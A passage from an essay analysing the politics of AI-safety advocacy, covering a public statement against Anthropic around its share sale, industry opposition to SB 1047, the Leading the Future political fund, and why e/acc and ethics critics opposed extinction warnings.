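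The statement does not mention extinction. Its signers agree that a company should not gain enormous power by promising to be more careful than others. Verdon can object to this because he fears monopoly, and Soares because he fears the AI itself. They would disagree about what to do next, since Verdon would want more companies to build powerful AI and Soares would want none to.

It was an efficient piece of communication, naming one company, using that company's own warnings as evidence and appearing on the day when reporters needed an opposing view for their stories about a share sale. It had no visible effect on the sale, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. It also carried a risk for the safety researchers who signed. Anthropic backs the political campaign for stronger safeguards, and voters who learn that the company's warnings are branding may decide that all such warnings are.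 But advocates have long been suspected of working for the companies, and it is hard to keep believing that about people who have denounced one of them just before its share sale.

### Tone, money and rules

The industry has responded more to the prospect of legislation than to frightening language. The *Time* essay predicted everyone's death and called for an end to AI development. It attracted ridicule and some outrage, but no one set up a fund to defeat its proposals, because no legislature was about to adopt them. SB 1047 was worded much more calmly and would have required far less, but Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Leading the Future appeared a year later, when several states were considering similar laws.

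Andreessen and Horowitz have described their reasons in much the same way. When they announced in July 2024 that they would support Trump, they complained about the Biden administration's plans for AI, its treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised gains. They would have disliked these policies even if nobody had warned about extinction.

The warnings still contributed to this opposition, since some lawmakers wrote their bills in response to them. But softer warnings that led to the same bills would have met the same opposition. The early advocates could avoid it only while they weren't asking the government to do anything.

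Money explains much less about the other critics. Many followers of e/acc had no company to protect and seem to have joined because they were young, liked technology and were tired of hearing that it would kill them. The ethics researchers had even less to gain financially. They objected to which dangers got attention and who was describing them. The choice of words and speakers probably did matter to these two groups. A warning that began with the workers and artists already harmed, and came from someone other than the head of an AI company, might have kept some of the ethics researchers as allies in 2023.

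Tone also affects what opponents can quote. An investor who fights a bill because it would cost him money will not say so on television if he can quote an advocate on airstrikes instead. Advocates can avoid giving him such quotes, but he will still have a financial reason to fight the bill. Bores, a former software engineer, had asked AI companies for safety plans and incident reports, and Leading the Future spent more against him than it spent for or against any other candidate.
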